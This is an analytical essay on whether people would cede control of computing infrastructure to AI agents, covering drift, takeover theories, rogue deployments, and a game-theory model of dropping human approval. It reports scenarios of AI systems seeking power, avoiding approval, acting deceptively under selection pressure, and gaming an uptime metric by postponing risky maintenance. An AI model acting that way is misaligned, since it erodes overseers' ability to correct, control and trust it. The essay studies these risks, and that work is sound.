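# Would people hand control of computing to AI systems, and what would depending on them cost?

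## What it means to control the world's computing

All computation runs on the computing substrate, a stack of physical and software layers. Power stations and chips are at the bottom, with programs that distribute work among machines and AI models at the top. Banks, hospitals, armies and telephone networks all depend on this substrate. People built it and still have authority over it, but they do more and more of the daily work of running it through AI agents, which are AI models set up to take actions on computers over many steps. Agents write and install software, monitor servers for faults and repair what breaks.

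This could conceivably go so far that people could no longer refuse the agents, or the company or government commanding them. Writers have worried about some version of this since 1863. How serious the prospect is depends a good deal on what control means, because a person can own a machine and have every right to switch it off, yet be unable to do so in practice.

### The layers

Different people control different layers, and what they can do with that control varies a lot.

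| Layer | Who controls it | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators, and some technology companies with their own plants | Cutting off a site, or deciding which new sites can open |
| Chip factories and chips | A handful of firms: TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits | Deciding who gets new capacity; governments can also forbid sales |
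| Data centres | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and their landlords | Physical access: staff can unplug, remove or replace a machine |
| Firmware, the software built into a device that runs before any other | Chip and server makers, who approve the updates | Starting, stopping or altering a machine from underneath its other software |
| Software that allocates machines and grants access | Cloud companies' engineers and each customer's administrators | Assigning work to machines, creating accounts, giving and withdrawing permissions |
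| Code repositories, the shared stores of program text | Hosts such as Microsoft's GitHub, and the maintainers who approve changes | Changing the programs that other layers will install at their next update |
| Networks | Telecoms carriers, cable owners and the large cloud companies | Connecting a site to the world or isolating it |
| AI models | Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; for models with downloadable weights, anyone with the hardware | Shaping how agents behave wherever they work |

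Control at the bottom of the stack is imprecise. Someone at a building's circuit breaker can stop everything in the building but can't stop one program and leave the rest running. An administrator higher up can stop a single process, or give one account full access to ten thousand machines. Code repositories don't fit this pattern neatly, because a change there has no effect at first and then spreads through updates to both firmware and access software.

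The division matters for AI because agents can already operate the software layers directly, since everything there is done by typed commands. Chip factories and power cables still need people to do physical work, so people keep a crude form of control, such as cutting the power, even where agents do all the detailed work.

### Owning a machine and being able to stop it

Suppose a hospital group owns a data centre's building and servers. This is legal ownership. The group's technology director may order a shutdown at any hour, so the group also has formal control, which is the legal right or nominal authority to direct, change or stop a system. Legal ownership and formal control often belong to different parties. For example, a property fund can own a building while a cloud company holds the lease and gives all the orders.

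Now suppose that the group began handing the running of the site to AI agents four years ago. The agents schedule the jobs, manage the passwords and patch the patient-record system, most of which they have rewritten. Only four of the thirty engineers remain, and none of them has ever restarted the records system without the agents' help. The director can still cut the power at the breaker, but if she does, the wards will lose their drug charts and ambulances will go elsewhere for at least a week, which the group would not survive. Nobody seized the site and the paperwork is still in order, but the group has lost effective control, meaning the practical ability to direct, change or stop a system and withstand the consequences.

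The cost in that definition is the exit cost, which covers everything lost or spent in giving up a system and going on without it, including the interruption. Effective control is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who would bear the exit cost. A national government might get this hospital through a terrible week that the hospital could not survive alone. An exit that would be ruinous overnight might also be manageable with two years' notice.

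People can depend on something that is very hard to give up without being subject to it. Cities depend on electricity at least as heavily as the hospital depends on its agents, and a long blackout kills people, but electricity has no aims. The companies that sell it do, which is one reason governments regulate their prices and restrict when they may disconnect a customer. Strategic dependence is dependence so hard to end that the other side can use it to extract concessions, so it requires another side that wants something and can withhold the service.

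So evidence of how badly society would suffer without AI-run computing establishes only half of strategic dependence. The other half concerns aims, and some philosophers doubt that AI systems can have any. One argument, originally from John Haugeland, is that a system must "give a damn" before it can be goal-driven, and that this takes a body and a place in a social world. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, thinks the argument should shift people's views but doesn't settle the matter, because future systems might meet the condition and goals in a weaker sense may be enough to cause trouble. Even if the argument is right, the hospital would still depend on the company that supplies its agents, and that company certainly has aims.

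### Drift, and acquisition without permission

People could lose effective control in two ways. The first is drift, in which many separate choices add up to a transfer of control, though none of them was a decision to transfer it. The hospital is an example of drift, and recent writers who warn of "gradual disempowerment" mostly have this route in mind. The second is acquisition without permission, in which AI agents come to run on computers, or to hold the keys to them, though nobody responsible for those computers agreed. A rogue deployment consists of agents that run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible.

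Drift and acquisition call for different remedies. Drift happens through a series of approvals, each defensible when it was given, so a security team looking for a breach would find none. A rogue deployment is a breach, so ordinary computer security tools apply, such as logs, restricted credentials, and an inventory of what each machine is doing. But drift can make acquisition easier, because an agent that already administers access for a whole company has very little left to break into.

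Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, uses "AI takeover" only for AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so, so the term does not cover both routes. Humanity could also be disempowered without a takeover, and Bales gives two examples. A group of people might use AI systems to seize power over everyone else. Or the spread of AI into more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand well enough to shape what happens. The hospital is a small case of the second example.

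Even if AI systems gain power, people don't necessarily lose it. Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But several parties can gain power-to at once. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and with it power-to, and her patients gain some too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. That argument is about power-to, so it doesn't by itself show that people would end up with less.

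Whether AI systems leave less for others depends partly on what resources they use. In Bales's example, a new mining technique can increase the supply of a resource for everybody, but a party that takes from a limited stock leaves less for others. Computing seems to include both cases. Better scheduling software gets more work out of the same chips, but a megawatt used by one data centre is not available to the town next door.

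Bales also divides disempowerment into three kinds, which need not arrive together:

- **Domination** is being under illegitimate power. On one view, which Bales describes without adopting, it is enough that the power exists, even if nobody ever uses it. A supplier that could shut the hospital down on a whim would dominate it on this view, however well it behaved.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life: to get food and shelter, form friendships, do something meaningful.
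- **Disenfranchisement** is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation.

People could live comfortably and still be disenfranchised. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems run a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

For takeover to disempower people radically, several more conditions would probably have to hold. Some systems would need goals that stretch over long times and large scales. To gain by ruling people, they would have to be strong enough to do so but still have something to get from human labour or fear from human resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve them better than trade. One of the assumptions Bales lists that would put AI systems in a position to succeed is that people voluntarily hand them substantial power. He finds the existing arguments for the most extreme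 of these claims speculative and leans towards scepticism. His scepticism is about takeover, though. People can also lose effective control through drift, even if no machine seeks power, and the older literature contains a good example of this.

### The idea from 1863 to 2000

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, raised this worry in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. Half joking, he described machines as a new kingdom of life, with people as the servants who feed them, mend them and help them breed. In his account, people and machines depend on each other. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as farmers treat their animals, because machines need people even to reproduce. He added that machines would need people in this way only until they could reproduce unaided. That condition is now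 called self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems could maintain and expand their own computing without human work.

Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection would prove "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is a fairly good test for the loss of effective control, because it depends on how hard it would be to give the machines up rather than on who legally owns them. It is too broad as a test for servitude, since people also cannot do without sewers but are not enslaved to them. Butler developed the ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as The Press recalled in 1935. The novel's imaginary country has destroyed its advanced machinery after a scholar made a similar argument.

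*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes how people could lose control of a machine even if it had no interests of its own. Almost everyone in the story lives alone in an underground cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, light and conversation. In theory the Machine is still "the creation and the implement of man", so people have never formally given up control. But each person understands only a portion of it, and those who understood the whole have died. When the music becomes faulty, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises a repair that never comes, and complaints to the Central Committee have to go through that same committee. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus later admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Then the communication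 system fails everywhere at once, and the people underground die in the dark. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it describes a coherent case in which humans lose effective control and no one else gains it.

In 1951, when real computers existed, Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid much of the groundwork for them, gave a BBC radio talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He also said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but he did not explain how this would happen.

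Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people could lose control of machines that act faster than people can understand them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that a machine must stay subject to its makers because they put everything into it. He cited checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He allowed that people might always come to understand what a machine does eventually, but this might happen only after the damage was done, just as a driver with working brakes may see a wall too late to stop.

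Wiener compared the problem to that of a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Likewise, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may have a working off switch and still go bankrupt on unsaleable stock, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped cheaply had he known in time, whereas in the hospital everyone knows where the switch is and what would be lost by using it. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant to be both intelligent and obedient, and supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have directed their Roman masters.

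The word "drift" was in use by 1977, when Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* had a section on "technological drift", subtitled "Uncertainty and Unintention". The best-known statement of the idea is *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with mail bombs. He signed it "FC" and threatened to kill again unless newspapers printed it. The FBI recommended publication in the hope of identifying the author. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that members of his family recognised his style of argument and went to the police.

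Kaczynski imagined that computer scientists had built machines able to do everything better than people. He thought people would let the machines make more of the decisions because the results were better, not because people deliberately gave up power or the machines seized it. Eventually, keeping society running would require decisions too complex for any human to make, and nobody could switch the machines off and expect to live. He also considered an outcome in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines.

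The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave part of his forthcoming book to Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, who read the passage there. Kurzweil named its author only on the next page, so the argument already troubled Joy when he learned it was Kaczynski's. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning and quoted it at length in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000.

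Kaczynski's passage is a chain of suppositions without evidence, and critics soon attacked it. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, summarized the premise as the human race letting itself "drift into dependency on machines", including software, and was badly disappointed by Joy's article as a whole. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, replying to Joy in *The Invisible Future*, granted that he was no Luddite but accused him of tunnel vision for following the technology forward and leaving society out. If they are right, the weak step in Kaczynski's argument is the assumption that people would keep deferring to machines even when they could see that stopping was getting harder.

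## Why people hand over control step by step, and whether that is voluntary

Competition could keep people deferring to machines even once they could see that stopping was getting harder. Kaczynski's critics doubted that people would do this, but people might well do it if whoever stopped first lost out to whoever didn't. A two-player game shows how this could happen even if nobody trusted or admired the machines.

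### Two operators and one rule

Suppose two companies run rival data centres. At both, AI agents write changes to the software, and an engineer has to approve each change before it goes live. Each company can keep this rule or drop it. If both keep it, each earns 10 million a year. If only one drops it, that company makes changes faster with fewer staff and wins customers, so it earns 14 million and its rival earns 4 million. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, customers get most of the savings through lower prices, and both companies have more failures to clean up, so each earns 7 million.

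| A company's choice | Earnings if the rival keeps approval | Earnings if the rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 10 | 4 |
| Drop approval | 14 | 7 |
| Drop approval and pay a charge of 5 | 9 | 2 |

A company that drops approval earns 14 rather than 10 if its rival keeps it, and 7 rather than 4 if its rival drops it too. Each company therefore does better by dropping approval whatever the other does, but if both drop it, they earn 7 each instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both boards may foresee this result and regret it, but a company that keeps approval alone earns only 4.

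Suppose the law puts a liability charge of 5 on any company that drops approval. If its rival keeps approval, a company now gets 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If its rival drops approval, the company gets 2 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Keeping approval is the better choice in both cases. For this to work, the charge has to be reasonably certain and exceed 4, which is what a company gains by dropping approval while its rival keeps it. If courts impose the charge only half the time, a company expects to pay 2.5, and dropping approval is the better choice again.

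Companies that compete year after year might keep approval without a charge. Each could keep it for as long as the other does, and abandon it for good if the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later year, so cheating doesn't pay if the company values next year's money at more than four-sevenths of this year's. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing, and approval is easy to fake, since an engineer can formally follow the rule by approving four hundred changes in an afternoon without properly reviewing them.

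The numbers are invented, but it is fairly clear what would determine them in practice. Waiting six hours for a reviewer may leave a known security hole open for that long. Reviewers cost money, and good ones are scarce. Some customers buy on price, but a bank might pay extra for human sign-off, which would raise the 4. The 14 would fall if an insurer refused to cover unreviewed changes or if the law required review.

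Competition among AI developers may have a similar structure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost, while society at large benefits. They suggest regulation, liability and mandatory insurance to make whoever causes harm pay for it.

The 7 is the most questionable number. If unreviewed changes turned out to be more reliable than reviewed ones, both companies might earn 12 without approval, and there would be no dilemma. Dropping approval would then be ordinary technical progress, at least financially for the companies. So the game explains why people might gradually lose control they would rather keep, but whether the companies are in such a game depends on how well the agents work.

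### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies, states and cultures. It starts from the observation that these systems serve people fairly well on the whole, though nothing guarantees it. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they need people to function. This is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

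Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for more than a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work.

The next step of the argument is that as AI systems do more of the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers have no leverage in a strike if nobody needs their labor. A government that taxes AI companies' profits rather than its citizens' wages has less reason to care whether those citizens are represented. Harmful incentives also get stronger, because an industry that once struggled to recruit because people disapproved of it can use AI instead.

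The damage then spreads between systems. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use that money to change laws and opinions, which makes it easier to replace more people. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that any AI systems rebel or even coordinate.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a state income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice from the usual statistics, since output could be growing quickly throughout.

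Of the market pressures Kulveit and colleagues describe, anticipatory disinvestment may matter most for data centres. People stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, once both expect machines to take it over. Over time, this would change the game between the two operators. A company that keeps human approval needs engineers who understand the system. If nobody has trained any for ten years, keeping approval costs more and achieves less.

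The argument's central claim is that institutions serve people because they need them. The closest historical test is probably the oil state, whose government can fund itself from oil rather than by taxing wages. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth went with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the test is limited because even the richest oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and clerks.

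The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the conclusion, also doubts that taxes matter so much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop turning up for work. Rulers have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative as long as those threats are real.

### Two precursors

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a shorter version of this worry in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. As such systems took over more decisions, society would get better at improving the measured results but lose the ability to achieve what it cares about. People would notice some of this and try to correct it, but with the same kind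 of tools. The second part of the essay describes a scenario closer to a takeover, in which systems come to seek influence because training happened to favour it.

An uptime target illustrates Christiano's problem. If a company judges AI agents by how rarely its service fails, the agents have a reason to postpone risky maintenance and the test in which staff shut everything down and restart it by hand. Measured uptime would improve each year while the company became less able to recover from a failure.

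In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI agents are subject to natural selection. Selection requires only variation, a way of passing traits on, and traits that affect how many copies survive. Developers make many versions of an agent, build new ones from old ones, and abandon those that customers don't want. Suppose one agent asks for approval half as often as its competitors and so finishes sooner. Customers choose it, its developer trains the next version from it, and after a few generations most agents on the market rarely ask for approval, even though nobody set out to reduce oversight.

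People choose which AI agents to use, at least at first, and people who breed animals often select for docility, which is how wolves became dogs. But Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to reward agents that take over human roles, and to favour selfish or deceptive behaviour as well. Whether it does depends on what buyers pay for, which also decides the game between the operators. For example, a buyer who is liable for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want one that asks before acting.

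### Objections and replies

Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes things worse. In their account, people slide towards disaster without organising against it, which isn't how people have usually behaved. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he thinks a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely.

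Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate part of this. They argue that people who tried to use the state to protect their economic position would find companies using corporate wealth to influence it. If governments can't agree to pause the development of AI, Mowshowitz sees little chance of them agreeing to restrain its use, since every firm and country would gain by breaking such an agreement.

Jedlička's examples also only partly support his critique. As he says, the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also foresees a bloc of people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and who would defend it against the others. If he is right, a smooth and quiet handover is less likely, but he expects conflict instead, and people could lose effective control in a conflict too.

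*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, raises a different objection to the worry about disempowerment. It argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true of formal control, which matters because the right to vote doesn't depend on having a useful job. But if a parliament votes to take its tax system back from AI agents, it can carry out that decision only if someone can run the system without them.

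Mowshowitz also discusses a response from the economist Tyler Cowen. As Mowshowitz reads him, Cowen assumes that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems acting together. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act on their own because this works better, and that owners who insist on deciding everything will lose to those who don't. Ownership does give people more control than Mowshowitz allows, since an owner can sell a system, replace it or change what it is for. But owning its servers did not help the hospital in the earlier example.

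*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) specifies more precisely what has to go wrong. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Permanent disempowerment requires that they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone doesn't show that either has happened. This seems right, and it means Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on the loss of influence being irreversible, which they assert more than they demonstrate.

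80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, lists further doubts. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or disempowerment might happen but fall well short of a catastrophe. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is, but still thinks more people should study them.

### What "voluntarily" can mean

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how his town, Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. Travellers drove or flew whenever the weather was good, so the railway lost money and closed, even though it was the only reliable way in or out in bad weather. Many of the people who had stopped using it would have paid something to keep it, but nobody ever asked them to make that choice. Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions".

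If every traveller acted voluntarily, did the town give up its railway voluntarily? Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, which is a reason to think nobody can complain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people may agree to a step without knowing where the steps lead, and might have refused had they known. Other people, such as the next generation, live with the result without having agreed to any of the steps.

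Cohen's objection seems stronger for drift, but it doesn't cover every case, because the two operators know exactly where they are heading. Their result is unwelcome because each can choose only for itself. If someone offered both companies a binding rule that neither may drop approval, both would sign, since 10 is better than 7. Willingness to accept such a rule is a fairly good test. If people would accept a rule that stops everyone, including themselves, from taking a step, the fact that they all take it isn't evidence that they want the outcome.

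*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will pass more decisions to AI as it gets smarter, until anyone who still decides for themselves is worse off for it. They could then keep their independence and accept the losses, or submit. Philosophers have long asked whether submitting under such terms is voluntary, and Thomas Hobbes gave an unusually firm answer.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined people who live in constant danger from one another and end it by agreeing to authorise a sovereign, which may be one ruler or an assembly. Each of them then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does. They made the agreement with each other and the sovereign promised nothing, so the sovereign cannot break it and they cannot withdraw. Hobbes considered the agreement voluntary even if people made it out of fear. He wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear the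 ship will sink does it willingly and could have refused.

By that standard, the company that drops approval to stay in business also acts willingly. But Hobbes's subjects all knowingly agree to the whole transfer, on condition that the others agree too. Nobody does this in a case of drift. The hospital's directors only ever approved one step at a time. Even if Hobbes is right that an authorisation can be irrevocable, the directors never authorised the whole transfer, and the hospital is kept from withdrawing by the exit cost instead.

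Hobbes also thought that subjects' obligations last only as long as the sovereign can protect them, but the hospital will still depend on its agents if they start to work badly.

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman draws on Hobbes to compare AI with states and corporations, which he also considers artificial agents. They outlive their members, borrow money in their own names, and make decisions that no single person makes. People created them, handed them a great deal of control, and became much safer and richer, though states with modern weapons also killed people on an unprecedented scale. If Runciman is right, people already have centuries of experience living under powerful artificial agents, and some of what they learned, such as holding elections and limiting what corporations may do, might apply to AI.

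The comparison is weakest on the point Kulveit and colleagues care about most, because states and corporations are made of people. Clerks can leak documents, soldiers can refuse to fire, and a company is in serious trouble if all its engineers resign. A corporation that runs on AI agents would have the powers Runciman describes without most of these limits. Runciman also worries about what happens when states and corporations join forces with AI, so he would probably not take much comfort from the history.

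### What people accept and what they refuse

Experiments suggest that people are selective about handing decisions to machines but easily persuaded to do it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more readily than the model's.

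*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reported that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants forecast students' test scores and could earn money for accuracy. About a third chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one slightly. People who could change a forecast by only two points were about as willing to use the model as those who could change it by ten.

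This result is worrying for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard, because it suggests that people will hand over most of a decision in exchange for a small say in it, and that they don't pay much attention to how small. An approval button that an engineer presses four hundred times in an afternoon may have the same effect. Other people don't need even a small say to defer to an algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that participants often gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. All these experiments used small stakes and simple forecasts, though, and none involved agents that act by themselves.

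People give more cautious answers when pollsters ask about AI in general. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 55% of American adults and 57% of the AI experts it surveyed wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. A person can want more control and still drift into having less by accepting each convenience, as the railway passengers did.

Accepting advice from a machine isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. In its account, deference becomes disempowering when, for example, it distorts people's picture of reality or leaves them with value judgements that aren't really their own. Someone who lets an agent schedule server maintenance, and could explain that choice, is deferring without losing much.

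Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control.

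The experts estimated that each of the 24 risks has more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could be, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks they rated most severe included power centralisation and competitive dynamics, meaning races that make developers careless, but not loss of agency.

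These figures need some discounting. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a scale based on deaths and dollars suits sudden harms better than gradual social change, which could have lowered the rating for loss of agency.

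The experts' comments are more informative here than the numbers. One feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what was wrong. Others disagreed about who makes the choices. One held users primarily responsible because they decide what to delegate. Another raised developers' rating to the highest level, arguing that they set the design and the limits before anyone uses the system.

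People sometimes refuse. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and voted against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes support Jedlička's claim that people organise against AI when it hurts them. But a data centre is large, its location is known, and its harms fall on voters who live nearby, whereas people outside a company may not even know when it stops reviewing its agents' changes. The votes also don't show that people refuse to let AI systems run things. A town that turns down a data centre may use AI agents in its own offices, and the company can build elsewhere.

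### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but stayed tools. They think much of this discussion is wrong to picture AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They don't use "normal" to mean minor or predictable, and had to explain this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to readers who took it that way.

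Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable model isn't yet a useful product, and that organisations adopt products slowly, particularly where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI that people control poorly to make too many errors to be worth buying. If they are right, the company that drops approval doesn't earn the payoff of 14, because it has a disastrous outage and loses its customers to the company that kept its engineers. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work, which is nearly the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

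Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more in their more recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, but maintain that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but say that these need serious reform. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central to managing the risks. For computing, resilience would presumably include being able to carry on when the agents fail.

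I think this position is strong because it considers how organisations behave, but some of the friction it relies on is human approval. Reviewers, sign-offs and staff who need retraining all slow adoption, and the company in the game saves money by removing them. Regulators can insist that hospitals and airlines keep them, but a cloud company may have no one except its customers to insist that it keep its change process. Slowing adoption also doesn't prevent it, though it gives people time to notice what is happening and object. How much of the running of computing people have already delegated is an empirical question.

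Part of the disagreement is about what counts as losing control. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort experts' views into three groups. One group expects AI to replace people in many or even most tasks, while people stay in the economy at least as owners and consumers. They don't see this as the end of human control. But if people own shares and spend the dividends while AI systems make the decisions, that fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Settling the question requires knowing whether such owners could change what the systems do, and what they would lose by trying.

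### Handing over control on purpose

Some handovers might be worth choosing. Suppose agents ran hospital systems with a tenth of the failures, and human reviewers introduced more faults than they caught. Requiring human approval would then lead to more deaths. People already bind themselves in similar ways when they expect better results. Parliaments, for example, let independent central banks set interest rates, even when they would have decided differently.

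80,000 Hours allows that a society with benevolent AI systems fundamentally in charge could look like a utopia, or that humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants. But it fears an unintended handover that few people would endorse, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience. Mowshowitz also accepts that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it good. He thinks this would be extremely hard, and that people who lose control by accident would have much worse prospects.

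A central bank differs from the hospital's agents because a parliament can change the bank's charter and appoint other people to run it. John Stuart Mill explained in *On Liberty* (1859) why being able to undo a choice matters. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because we usually respect someone's choice out of respect for his freedom, and this choice would end it. The same objection applies to a deliberate, well-informed handover of control unless people could reverse it.

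For a handover to be acceptable, people would probably need to decide on the transfer as a whole, with a fair idea of what it involves and a tolerable alternative. They would also need to keep the staff and equipment to take the work back, and to practise doing so. This costs money every year, and a competitor would be tempted to cut it. Even then, some people would have voted against the transfer and others would be too young to vote. Constitutions have the same problem, and most deal with it by including an amendment procedure.

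## How much of computing AI systems already run

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at some leading AI companies, and agents can change live cloud services without a person approving each step. People still put up the buildings, generate the power, make the chips and decide what to buy.

AI systems have more freedom at some layers of computing than at others. A system advises if a person has to carry out its recommendations. It acts with approval if it can do the work itself but a person must agree first. It acts alone if the work goes ahead unless somebody steps in.

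| Layer | What AI systems do | How much freedom they have |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms | Mostly advise |
| Chip design | Propose layouts and small changes to circuits | Act with approval, since engineers check a design before manufacture |
| Chip factories | Look for defects and predict when machines will need repair | Mostly advise; no public figure |
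| Data-centre buildings | Adjust the cooling | Act alone within set limits at some Google sites |
| Firmware | Write some of the code | Act with approval, since makers sign the updates; no public figure |
| Software that allocates machines and grants access | Investigate faults, change settings and write scheduling rules | Anything from advising to acting alone, depending on the operator's settings |
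| Code repositories | Write changes and review them | Mostly act with approval, but often nobody reads every line |
| Networks | Look for faults and suggest fixes | Mostly advise; no public figure |
| AI models | Write much of the code that trains and tests the next models | Mixed; people decide what to build and release |

Software was making decisions about how to run computers long before modern AI. For about two decades, a Google program called Borg has chosen which machine runs which job, without a person approving each choice. Borg follows rules that engineers wrote, but an AI agent can take steps that nobody listed in advance, so permission to act without approval allows it to do much more.

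### Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the filing for its share sale that Claude now writes about 90% of its code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In an amended filing, Anthropic said that the share was more than 90% in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the average for 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

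More code isn't necessarily more useful, but it is harder to supervise. An engineer who wrote a hundred lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500, more than anyone could check closely day after day.

At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers had to approve the AI-generated code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest available figure comes from a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In all these percentages, code counts as AI-written whether an engineer specified the change in detail or asked for a result in one sentence.

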